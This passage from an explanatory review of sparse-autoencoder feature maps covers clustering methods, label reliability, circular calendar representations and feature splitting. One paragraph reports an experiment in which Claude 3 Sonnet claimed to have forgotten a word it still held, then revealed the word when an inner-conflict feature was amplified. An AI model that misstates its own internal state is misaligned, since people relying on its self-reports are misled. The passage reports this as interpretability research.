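The third neighbourhood that Templeton and colleagues describe surrounds a feature for inner conflict. It does not separate into clean clusters, but they still find themes in different parts of it. Features about balancing trade-offs lie near others about opposing principles and legal conflict, and both groups are fairly far from features about emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt. UMAP tends to exaggerate separation, so a neighbourhood that looks continuous on the map is probably continuous in the full space too. The themes are less certain, because the researchers drew the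 boundaries by eye where there were no gaps between groups of features.

The map is also missing some of the model's knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A gap in the map is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. Several features may also represent a concept together. For example, New York City would not need its own feature if the dictionary had features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

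### Mapping only some of the features

Yan and colleagues argue against mapping every feature, because tens of thousands of dots cover each other and many features are of such poor quality that a complete map may not mean much. Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, starts from a list of concept words sorted into categories. For each word, it retrieves the features whose labels have a similar text embedding, with a default cosine similarity threshold of 0.5. They tried it with 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and with 1,683 academic topics from eight disciplines.

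The tool shows the retrieved features on a UMAP map and next to it as a network made with a method called ball mapper, which works in the full space. Ball mapper picks some features as centres, until every feature lies within a set radius of at least one of them. Each centre and the features around it become a node, and a line joins two nodes that share a feature. Suppose a honey feature lies at a distance of 0.5 from a sugar feature and 0.55 from a bee feature, while sugar and bee are 0.8 apart. A ball of radius 0.6 around honey then contains all three, although sugar and bee are not close to each other. (The distances are invented, but Yan and colleagues did find a node containing sugar, honey and bee, on the boundary between food and animals.)

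The UMAP maps for the everyday concepts showed a dense mass in the early layers, two large clusters in the middle layers and a more integrated arrangement in the late layers. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that the model starts with general representations, specialises them and then combines them. One example they examined more closely does not fit this interpretation well, because features for food and electronic devices were mixed together in layer 0 and clearly separated in layer 25, the last layer.

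In the middle layers, ball mapper showed many small clusters where UMAP showed two large ones. Part of this difference comes from the ball mapper tool's default settings, which shrink the radius until no node has more than five features and so favour small groups whatever the data look like.

The tool leaves out every feature whose label matches nothing on the list, so the space between food and electronics on its maps may be full of omitted features. The separation is still evidence that the two categories lie apart, because labels determine which features appear but not their positions. It doesn't show whether food features are isolated in the whole dictionary.

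A feature's label may not explain its position on the map. In one example, a search for "fox" repeatedly returned a Fox News feature in different layers, with a wolf feature as its nearest neighbour. A broadcaster has little to do with wolves, so the word "fox" probably brings the two together. Either the feature also represents the animal and its label is too narrow, or its position reflects the word more than the meaning.

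### A map of labels

Concept Explorer, the tool that Marcílio-Jr and Eler built for SmolLM2, positions features by their labels. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the model and collected the 16 passages on which each feature fired most strongly. GPT-5 mini used these passages to write each feature's label, a short description.

One published map uses HUMAP, a version of UMAP with several levels, to avoid the clutter of showing 36,864 dots in a single picture. HUMAP builds UMAP's usual network of weighted links between points, then runs random walks on it, where the probability of each step is proportional to the weight of the link. The points that the walks visit most often become landmarks, and the next level up shows only those. HUMAP measures how similar two landmarks are by how much their surroundings overlap, and lays them out with UMAP. A user can select a landmark to see the lower-level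 points in its region.

In a group of punctuation features, Marcílio-Jr and Eler found features for sentence endings and a rare one for dashes and list markers. One landmark for symbols expanded into 20 features, which split into programming tokens, list separators, and a mixture of placeholder markers and Java annotations.

Some of this structure seems to come from the labelling process. The prompt to GPT-5 mini used double angle brackets to mark the token on which a feature fired. Several resulting descriptions treat these brackets as part of the text, and one mentions tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The placeholder markers in the symbol group are also pairs of double angle brackets, so they are probably an artefact of the prompt.

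At least six of the published descriptions are near-duplicates about decorative symbols that mark menus and lists, so their dots would sit together even if their decoder directions differed. The tool's search for rare concepts has the same problem. It looks for isolated points and small regions, but on a map built from descriptions, an isolated point is a feature with an unusual description, and that feature may fire often.

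### What have people used the maps for?

The main practical use of these maps is finding new features near a known one. Templeton and colleagues report that they found some interesting features this way, though they don't say how many. They searched for neighbours by cosine similarity, which doesn't require drawing a map. Their primary method for finding features was to give the model a prompt about the subject and look at which features fired most strongly.

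Searching by prompt and searching by neighbours turn up different features. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases involving "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. Most of these concern the words in the prompt. The neighbourhood of the bridge feature includes features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are not in the prompt. Searching by neighbours is therefore most useful when the researcher does not know what else to look for.

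The inner-conflict feature is at the centre of one of the three tours, but Templeton and colleagues found it without the map. They asked the model to forget a word, which it claimed to have done, and checked which features were active just before its reply. When they forced the inner-conflict feature to twice its maximum strength, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

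The clearest measurement of a practical benefit concerns steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activations while the model writes. Finding the right multiple takes many trials. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the decoder directions alone could indicate how large a multiple is needed. They selected features that respond to harmful requests and increased the multiple in steps up to 20, until the model's refusal rate on 100 prompts had risen by 10 percentage points.

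Features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need a smaller steering multiple. Khan and colleagues measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between a feature and its 50 nearest neighbours. The rank correlation between crowding and the required multiple was −0.29 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and around −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The relationship disappeared in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, where steering mostly produced broken text.

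Their explanation is that steering one feature also pushes its neighbours. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a push of 5 along one amounts to a push of 2 along the other. When the neighbours also promote refusal, these pushes add up.

The saving is modest, because crowding helps to rank features but explained almost none of the variance in the size of the multiple. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, which caught only 57.5% of them and may have hidden part of the relationship. They also left side effects for later work, and a push that spreads to many neighbours could well have more of them. Like the neighbour search, their method uses the decoder directions and needs no picture.

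Other researchers have compared models by looking at their maps. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained two versions of ALBERT, a small text model, to detect suicidal thoughts, one on Reddit posts and the other on a mixture of Reddit posts and posts ChatGPT wrote to cover neglected risk factors. They mapped each version's features and labelled each feature with the topic whose posts activated it most. The version trained on the mixture had more features for immigration, perfectionism and family issues, and these features formed more compact patches on the map. The researchers concluded that the ChatGPT posts had made the model's representation of these topics clearer.

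Comparing patches is weak evidence for this. UMAP evens out density, so a patch that looks more compact on one map than on another does not necessarily contain features that are closer together. Every feature also received a topic, even if it barely responded to its best match.

Ghanadian and colleagues also measured the cosine distance between average feature activations on posts about a topic and on unrelated Reddit posts. For immigration, the distance rose from 0.015 in the first model to 0.199 in the second. This supports the view that the second model processes such posts differently, but it does not test the positions on the map, because the distance is computed from activations. The topic posts were synthetic and the unrelated ones were real, so the increase may partly reflect the second model's training on synthetic text.

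Maps plausibly help people browse features, but none of these studies measured whether people find features faster, or find better ones, with a map than with a search box. Yan and colleagues, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler, support their tools with examples they worked through themselves.

### Who chose the neighbourhoods?

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have about 15 million live features in total, and the tour covers the neighbourhoods of three. Templeton and colleagues describe these only as "several features of interest" and don't give a rule for choosing them. One author chose which regions to describe in each neighbourhood. Templeton and colleagues write that looking at neighbours "consistently surfaces features that share a related meaning or context", but they don't say how often it fails.

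The inner-conflict neighbourhood was not a flattering choice, and the interactive map lets anyone inspect other features, which partly answers the suspicion of cherry-picking. But visitors to the map know which features are neighbours before they judge whether those features are related, and people easily find connections between things they have been told belong together.

A fairer test would pick central features at random, give a rater the labels of ten true neighbours and ten random features, mixed together, and ask which belong with the central feature. Bricken and colleagues had already used blind rating to compare features with neurons. The maps alone show that some neighbourhoods make sense to the people who built the maps, but not what share of all neighbourhoods would.

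### How much can the labels prove?

Even a blind test would rely on the labels, which mostly describe a feature at its strongest. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text fitted the label for about 1,000 activations of each of four features. The fit was very good for strong activations but worsened as they got weaker. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transport infrastructure fires weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

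Weak activations are much more common than strong ones, so a typical text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is probably not about the bridge. The label leaves out these weaker responses, but they may support the feature's position on the map. A feature that also responds weakly to other landmarks in the city belongs next to the Alcatraz feature.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weaker fit. A feature's strength may reflect the model's confidence, or how central an example is to the concept. The autoencoder may also have separated the concepts imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong. They chose these four features because the labels were straightforward, so the labels of other features may well fit less closely.

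It is even harder to measure whether a feature activates whenever its concept is present. As a basic check, "Scaling Monosemanticity" used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation every time. The paper had no reliable way to produce unbiased test texts for abstract concepts.

Reading the strongest examples can also suggest the wrong label. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python function. It did not fire on typing errors in English prose, but it did fire on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero. The researchers decided that it represented errors in code rather than typing errors in general. They reached this label only by writing new texts to test their guesses, and most labels on a map have not been tested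 this way.

Steering is a more relevant check for a map because it uses the decoder direction, which also determines where the feature appears. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum strength, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. The direction is therefore related to the bridge, and the label does not rest only on the texts that activate the feature. But Templeton and colleagues note that interesting effects usually required strengths outside the range seen in normal text, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the feature does when it fires weakly.

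A high score for a label doesn't prove much about the model. Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a version of their one-layer model with randomised weights, which shouldn't have learned any concepts. In the automatic test, where Claude predicts activations from a label, features from the randomised model had a higher median score than those from the real model. Many of them fired on only one token, which makes them easy to describe and predict. Among the remaining features, the real model's scored higher.

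The real model also did better when Claude was given a feature's label and judged whether the tokens that the feature makes more likely would plausibly follow. Its median was 0.74, while the randomised model's was 0.5, which is chance level. So a label that describes only the text on which a feature fires can look excellent even when the feature reflects patterns in the text and nothing the model has learned. The same could be true of a neighbourhood whose labels form a tidy theme. A map of the randomised model's features would help to show how much of that tidiness comes from the text alone.

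## Do the groups exist in the full space?

A cluster on a UMAP map may reflect a grouping among the decoder directions, or UMAP may have created it. One way to tell is to cluster the directions in the full space and see whether groups still appear. Bricken and colleagues ran HDBSCAN on a UMAP layout, so their clusters do not settle this.

### How HDBSCAN finds groups

HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) finds regions where points are packed more densely than in the surrounding space. The user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, but does choose k, the number of neighbours used to estimate density, and the minimum cluster size.

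The algorithm first gives each feature a core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. If k = 3 and feature A's nearest neighbours are at cosine distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, its core distance is 0.5. A's closest neighbour, B, is in a sparser region. Its nearest neighbours are at 0.3 (A), 0.9 and 0.95, so its core distance is 0.95.

HDBSCAN then replaces the distance d between two features with their mutual reachability distance:

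m(a, b) = max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b))

A and B are only 0.3 apart, but their mutual reachability distance is 0.95. HDBSCAN therefore treats an isolated feature as far from everything, including its nearest neighbour. UMAP does nearly the opposite, because it links every feature to its nearest neighbour at full strength.

Next, HDBSCAN connects all the features with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins them with the smallest total mutual reachability distance. It then cuts the links one at a time, longest first, breaking the tree into smaller pieces. If a cut leaves a piece with fewer features than the minimum cluster size, those features drop out of the cluster. If both pieces are large enough, the cluster splits into two.

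This produces a hierarchy of clusters within clusters, from which HDBSCAN keeps the most stable. Stability is measured with λ, which is 1 divided by the distance at which a cut happens. Each member contributes the λ at which it leaves the cluster minus the λ at which the cluster formed, and the cluster's stability is the sum of these differences. Suppose six features become a separate cluster at a distance of 0.9, split into two groups of three at 0.8, and each group holds together until 0.5. The cluster of six has a stability of 6 × (1.25 − 1.11) = 0.83. Each group of three has a stability of 3 × (2 − 1.25) = 2.25, or 4.5 together, so HDBSCAN keeps the small groups. If the small groups had fallen apart at 0.78, their combined stability would have been only 0.19, and HDBSCAN would have kept the cluster of six. HDBSCAN treats any feature outside the clusters it keeps as noise.

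### Most features end up as noise

In an informal 2024 study, researchers ran HDBSCAN with cosine distance on the decoder directions of public autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b, allowing clusters as small as three features.

Some clusters were easy to interpret. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, 17 features for compass directions, such as "northern" and "southern", formed a cluster. In layer 5, one cluster contained features for the days of the week and a feature for "Yesterday". Another contained five features that fire on different uses of the word "side". This group seems to depend on a shared word more than a shared meaning, like the Fox News feature next to a wolf feature in Gemma.

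The map layout could not have produced these groups, because the team clustered the features before drawing the maps. It is less clear how typical the groups are. The team described only a handful, although cluster numbers in layer 5 go up to at least 1,296. They also did not report a comparison with random directions, which would have shown how many groups of three to expect by chance.

HDBSCAN assigned most features to no cluster. In every layer of Gemma-2-2b, it labeled more than 90% of them as noise. It clustered a larger share in GPT-2 small, but only about 35% even in the best layer.

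Noise features aren't necessarily bad. The team had hoped that the noise category would collect the poor features, such as those that fire on the marker at the start of a text, but it contains nine-tenths of all features, which makes it useless for sorting them. A feature with one close relative, like B in the example, counts as noise. So does a feature in an evenly filled region where every neighbour is related but no part is denser than the rest. Nearby features could therefore be related throughout Gemma's dictionary even if it had hardly any clusters. The share of noise also depends on the settings, and density is difficult to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

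The result counts against the view that the dictionary consists of well-separated clusters. The team's maps show only the clustered features, so a map of one Gemma layer leaves out at least nine in ten features. As on Yan and colleagues' maps, the missing features may lie in the gaps between clusters. The team also noticed that maps of neighbouring layers, such as layers 11 to 14 of Gemma, look alike, but this applies only to the clustered minority. Plotting the noise features in grey would let readers see them alongside the clustered ones.

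### Circles of days, months and years

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, clustered decoder directions for a different reason. They suspected that a model represents some concepts in a plane or larger subspace, and that no single direction can represent them.

If the activations for such a concept lie on a circle, two features are enough to span its plane, but both would have to fire on almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The autoencoder will probably learn more features, spaced around the circle, with only a few active at once. Neighbouring features then have similar decoder directions, so clustering by cosine similarity should group them together. In a test on artificial data with two circles in separate planes, this clustering recovered both almost exactly.

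For layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with about 25,000 features, they used spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities into a chosen number of groups, here 1,000. This method assigns every feature to a group, so it would produce groups even if the features had no real clusters. For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, with 65,536 features, they linked each feature to the two closest by cosine similarity, deleted links below 0.5, and treated each connected piece as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 features each.

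Connected pieces can be long chains, so two features in the same piece may not be similar. If A and C both have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with B, the similarity between A and C may be as low as −0.28. Whether a group stays connected also depends on the threshold. Six features spaced evenly around a flat circle have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with their neighbours, just enough to connect them at a threshold of 0.5. With five features, the similarity would be 0.31 and none of them would be connected. Engels and colleagues found that a low threshold merged everything into one cluster and a high one separated everything, but the weekday cluster appeared across a fairly stable range in between.

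A cluster could still be a set of separate concepts that happen to lie close together. To find the clusters that form a single multi-dimensional representation, Engels and colleagues rebuilt activations from each cluster's features alone and examined the shape of the points, two principal components at a time. They call a shape reducible if some rotation splits it into independent parts, like latitude and longitude. A shape is also reducible if a rotation separates its points into subsets, at least one of which has fewer dimensions, as when each breed of dog has its own axis.

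Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they used two scores. The separability index is

S = min over rotations of I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing a says about b. The mixture index is

M = max over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < 0.1 √E[(v·f + c)²])

where f is a point, v a direction and c a shift. M is the largest share of the points that fit inside a thin band. A circle has a high S, because a position along one axis leaves only two possible positions along the other, however one rotates it. It has a low M, because no thin band contains many of its points.

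In GPT-2 small, three clusters formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, arranged in order. The researchers found these by looking through about 500 clusters. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), the three came 9th, 28th and 15th. These ranks support the visual impression that the shapes are unusual, but several unexplained clusters ranked above them. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first tracked intensity, so the full shape is more like a cone.

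Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. "Weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. But the researchers inspected about 2,000 Mistral clusters and found no other obvious case. They do not know whether such representations are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their clustering method misses them.

### Does the model use the circle?

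Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them calendar sums such as "Two days from Monday is", 49 for days and 144 for months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day sums and 125 of the month sums right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. So a clear shape in the activations doesn't guarantee that the model can use it.

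For the two larger models, they fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activation at the day's token to a position on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire activation. In Mistral, they also tried positions all over the plane, including ones no day occupies, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

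The most relevant test for feature maps used the plane that they had found by clustering decoder directions. They measured the effect as the model's score, or logit, for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. In layer 8 of Mistral, the plane from the clustering scored −2.01 and a circle fitted directly to the activations scored −2.58. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the plane scored −2.32, while the fitted circle had almost no effect (0.03). Grouping decoder directions by angle alone therefore led to a part of the activation space that the model relies on, which is much stronger evidence for the group than a tidy set of labels.

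Later work has narrowed the claim. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle but doesn't add on it. Asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes six plus eight as 14 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for other tasks. This suggests that the circle is more a way of storing the month than of calculating with it. The interventions are compatible with this, because moving the activation around the circle changes which month the model reads.

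The other question is whether the days form a continuous ring or just seven separate points on a circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" on a day moved its activation slightly towards the previous day, and "very late" towards the next, as if the ring were continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the largest was about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

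Gupta and colleagues then had the model predict an hour, with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in the direction that separates "early" from "late" changed the prediction by one to two hours. That direction lies outside the plane of the ring, so the model does represent the time of day, but not in that plane.

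They also looked for activations between the days in ordinary web text. The activations seemed widely scattered at first, but most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together. Once they subtracted that shared movement, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

They also steered the activation around the ring in an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how reliably such flat regions correspond to the activations a model normally produces. The weekday names also account for much of the pattern. The "weekend" position in Mistral may still be a meaningful point between two days, since Gupta and colleagues tested only the seven day names.

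Seven separate states are easier to map than a continuous ring, because a dot for each day leaves less out. But the finding complicates the irreducibility test. A straight line through any two of seven exact points on a ring contains 2/7 of them, so under a strict reading of the definition the weekdays would be a mixture, and therefore reducible. The softer score doesn't reveal this, because 2/7 is about 0.29, which is still fairly low.

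### Grouping features by when they fire

Every method so far depends on decoder directions, but features can also form a group because of when they fire. The simplest way to find such groups is to use the co-occurrence distance from earlier, but it has three weaknesses. Features that fire almost everywhere co-occur with everything. Features can also fire together only because they share a topic. Finally, features for alternatives, such as Monday and Tuesday, rarely fire on the same token, so a token-by-token count puts them almost as far apart as possible.

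Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, deal with these problems by borrowing the Ising model from physics, which describes how neighbouring magnets influence one another. They ignore how strongly each feature fires and record only s = 1 if it is active and s = −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of active features a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

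The first sum runs over all pairs of features and the second over single features. The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct connection between i and j, and is zero exactly when the two are independent given all the other features. Suppose features for "referee" and "touchdown" fire together only because both tend to accompany a feature for American football. They co-occur often, but their coupling is close to zero once the model includes the football feature.

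Features that jointly represent something have positive couplings, while features that divide a concept among themselves, as weekday features may, have negative ones. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features by the size of the coupling and ignore its sign, which puts Monday and Tuesday together because each tends to rule out the other. On artificial data made from 48 known shapes, the couplings separated the shapes clearly when the autoencoder had a moderate number of active features, but less well with very few or very many.

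They then compared five measures of similarity between features in Llama-3.1-8B:

- Decoder cosine similarity.
- Conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature is active given that the other is.
- Pearson correlation between the strengths of the two features.
- Pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two features fire together with how often they would if they were independent.
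- Ising couplings.

A test with three features each for colours, days and temperatures checked whether each measure rated features of the same subject as similar and features of different subjects as dissimilar. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three subjects most clearly. Decoder cosine similarity and Pearson correlation failed this test.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that a group is defined by its features firing together, not by the directions they point in. For example, two features that span a plane may have nearly perpendicular decoder directions even though they always fire together. This explains why cosine similarity might fail, but Pearson correlation, which does use activations, failed too, so the choice of statistic evidently matters as well.

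Nine features are also too few to settle the question, and the way they were chosen may have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhalla and colleagues pick the features for a concept greedily, by taking the decoder direction that explains the most variance, removing its contribution, and repeating. This procedure tends to skip directions close to those already chosen. If they chose the nine features this way, the features for each subject would have had unusually different directions, and cosine similarity would have had little chance of grouping them.

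### Is decoder cosine the right measure for a map?

The two lines of evidence disagree about the days of the week. Cosine similarity failed to group the three day features in Llama-3.1-8B, but it found a weekday cluster in GPT-2 small, in both the HDBSCAN study and the work of Engels and colleagues, and again in Mistral. The studies used different models, layers and autoencoders, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that cosine similarity finds some real groups and misses others. If so, a tight cluster on a map of decoder directions is worth investigating, but a wide gap between two features is weak evidence that they are unrelated.

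The right similarity measure also depends on what the map is for. Cosine similarity is the natural choice for questions about the directions themselves, such as Khan and colleagues' question about steering. For finding which features together represent one concept, conditional co-activation or Ising couplings seem better on present evidence. Decoder directions still help once the group is known. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the shape of a concept more faithfully by projecting activations onto the space spanned by the group's decoder directions than by using the features' strengths as coordinates.

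Couplings have practical drawbacks. A dictionary of 32,768 features, the size Bhalla and colleagues used, has about 537 million pairs of features, and the estimated couplings depend on the text researchers run through the model. When Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to a whole dictionary without choosing subjects in advance, they recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But they call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable", because many features respond to a mixture of things and blur the signal.

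Another option is to group the activations instead of the features. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divided the activation spaces of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions. Each region has a centre and ten directions along which activations vary around it. Some regions covered a single word such as "National", others a broad theme such as films, and several neighbouring regions together covered the emotions. As the number of regions grew, most became narrow in Gemma but stayed broad in Llama. This method doesn't need a measure of similarity between features, but it fits regions to any set of activations, so it can't show that the regions are separate.

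Engels and colleagues suggested linking two features if their decoder directions are similar enough or they co-occur strongly enough, and expected this to improve their clusters considerably. A map could use the same idea by leaving the dots where the decoder directions put them and drawing lines between strongly coupled features. Long lines would show related features that the cosine measure had separated.

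## What happens when the dictionary grows?

The number of features in a cluster depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in a dictionary of 512 features, three in one of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. They called this feature splitting. One feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several in a larger one, which respond to narrower ranges of text but have similar decoder directions.

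The San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet follows the same pattern, with one feature in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. These dictionaries have about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million live features, so San Francisco's share stayed about the same. This may be a coincidence, because Templeton and colleagues count no other split this way, and the number of base64 features only tripled while the dictionary grew eightfold.

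Researchers train each dictionary from scratch, so feature splitting is a pattern they find by comparing separate dictionaries, not a feature literally dividing. How much splitting they find depends on the rule they use to match features across dictionaries.

### Three kinds of base64

The one base64 feature in the smallest dictionary seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The middle dictionary has three base64 features, which together cover about the same tokens. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two make largely the same next tokens more likely, except that the digit feature gives much less weight to digits.

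Bricken and colleagues trace this difference to the tokeniser, which merges neighbouring digits into one token, so "89" always becomes a single token. The token after a digit token is therefore unlikely to be another digit, even in a random string. The model can improve its predictions by treating the two cases differently.

The third feature had no obvious rule at first, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This led the researchers to decode the strings on which each of the three features fired most strongly. Only the third feature's strings contained stretches of readable text, so it appears to distinguish base64 that encodes ordinary text from base64 that encodes something else.

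Decoding the strings is a better check than reading them and guessing a theme, because the answer doesn't depend on the reader's judgement. However, decoding covers only the strongest examples.

Splitting also explains some features that look like mistakes. Small dictionaries contain many features that fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. Using MLP capacity for this has little benefit, since the model could learn which tokens usually follow "P" without the MLP. Searching larger dictionaries by hand, Bricken and colleagues found many "P" features, each of which fires in a different context and affects the prediction differently. The single "P" feature was probably a blend of these. Searching a whole dictionary by hand isn't practical.

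### Linking features across sizes

Bricken and colleagues linked features automatically by comparing when they fire. The cosine similarity of two features' activations on the same tokens would understate the match between a specific feature and its broader counterpart, because the specific feature doesn't fire on most tokens where the broader one does.

Their masked cosine similarity avoids this. It calculates the cosine once using only the tokens where the first feature fires, and again using only the tokens where the second fires, then keeps the larger value. Suppose feature A has strengths (1, 1, 1, 1) on four tokens and feature B has strengths (2, 2, 0, 0). The plain cosine is

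(1·2 + 1·2) / (2 × √8) ≈ 0.71

The lists are (1, 1) and (2, 2) on the two tokens where B fires, and their cosine is 1. Keeping only the tokens where A fires leaves the lists unchanged, so their cosine is still 0.71. The masked similarity is the larger of the two values, 1.

The researchers linked two features if this value exceeded about 0.4. A and B would pass with either measure, but if B were rarer, the pair might pass only with the masked cosine. For example, if A fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens and B fires on only one of them, the plain cosine is 0.1 and the masked cosine is still 1.

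The measure overstates how similar very rare features are to others. If a feature fires on a single token in the sample, its masked similarity with every other feature active on that token is 1, because any two lists of one positive number point in the same direction. Bricken and colleagues left their group of extremely rare features out of the analysis, which removes the worst cases. They chose the threshold to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing some of its richness, so the number of links doesn't measure how much splitting occurs.

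One example graph starts with three features for technical writing in the 512-feature dictionary. One of them fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The 16,384-feature dictionary has separate versions of this feature for several fields. The machine-learning version makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, the one for abstract algebra and topology does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory does so for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". Larger dictionaries also have separate features for "the" and "a", which come before slightly different nouns.

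Features merge as well as split between one size and the next, so the graph is not a tree. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for a token and another for a type of text. A larger dictionary might have a feature for that token in that type of text, which would link to both. On a feature map, such a feature can't be close to both of its parents if they are far apart.

Other researchers have linked features by their decoder directions, which requires only the trained weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared this with a measure based on activations in two dictionaries for GPT-2 small. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, one measure explained 87% of the variance in the other, so the choice between them matters little for close pairs but could matter for distant ones.

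*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) matched each feature in a large dictionary to the most similar direction in a smaller one. Both dictionaries were trained on embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector. Some features recurred almost unchanged, with similar directions, activations and labels. Others covered part of what their match covered, and a few bore little relation to their match. Recurring features were much more common when the autoencoder could use only a few features per text, so how much features split depends on sparsity as well as dictionary size.

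Researchers can also look for splitting within a single dictionary. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) uses the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour as a proxy, on the grounds that features that split a concept tend to have very similar directions. This takes little compute, but it can't distinguish the pieces of a broader feature from separate concepts that happen to have similar directions.

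### New concepts as well as finer ones

Some features in a larger dictionary cover concepts that the smaller one has no feature for, rather than splitting its existing features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, a larger dictionary has earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but even the nearest features in the 1-million-feature dictionary don't seem related to earthquakes.

Whether a concept has a feature depends largely on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. They prompted the model with each concept and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude labelled these features, and a human judged whether any label singled out the concept. A feature labelled "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely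 count as a feature for Feynman, but one labelled "mid-20th-century physicists" would not.

In each of the three dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have a feature if its frequency exceeded a threshold slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. The threshold was about one mention per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and one per 12 million for the largest. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a feature nearly coincided.

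*Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests a possible link to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary covered the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/N, so doubling the dictionary would halve the frequency a concept needs to get a feature. But dictionaries don't give each concept exactly one feature. The paper's largest dictionary has eleven features for San Francisco but seems to lack one for many of the London boroughs. A common subject can therefore gain many features before a rarer one gets its first.

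If the relationship continues to hold, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. If the autoencoder also has to see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, a dictionary ten times larger needs ten times as much text. Training compute grows with the product of dictionary size and amount of text, so it would be a hundred times higher. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) instead proposes training specialised autoencoders to capture rare concepts in a particular domain.

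There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. Templeton and colleagues counted mentions by searching for each concept's name with a space on either side, so the count for the element lead includes the verb "lead". They also trained the autoencoders on text very similar to the model's own training data, so it is unclear whether a concept has to be common in the model's training data or in the autoencoders'.

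### Stitching two dictionaries together

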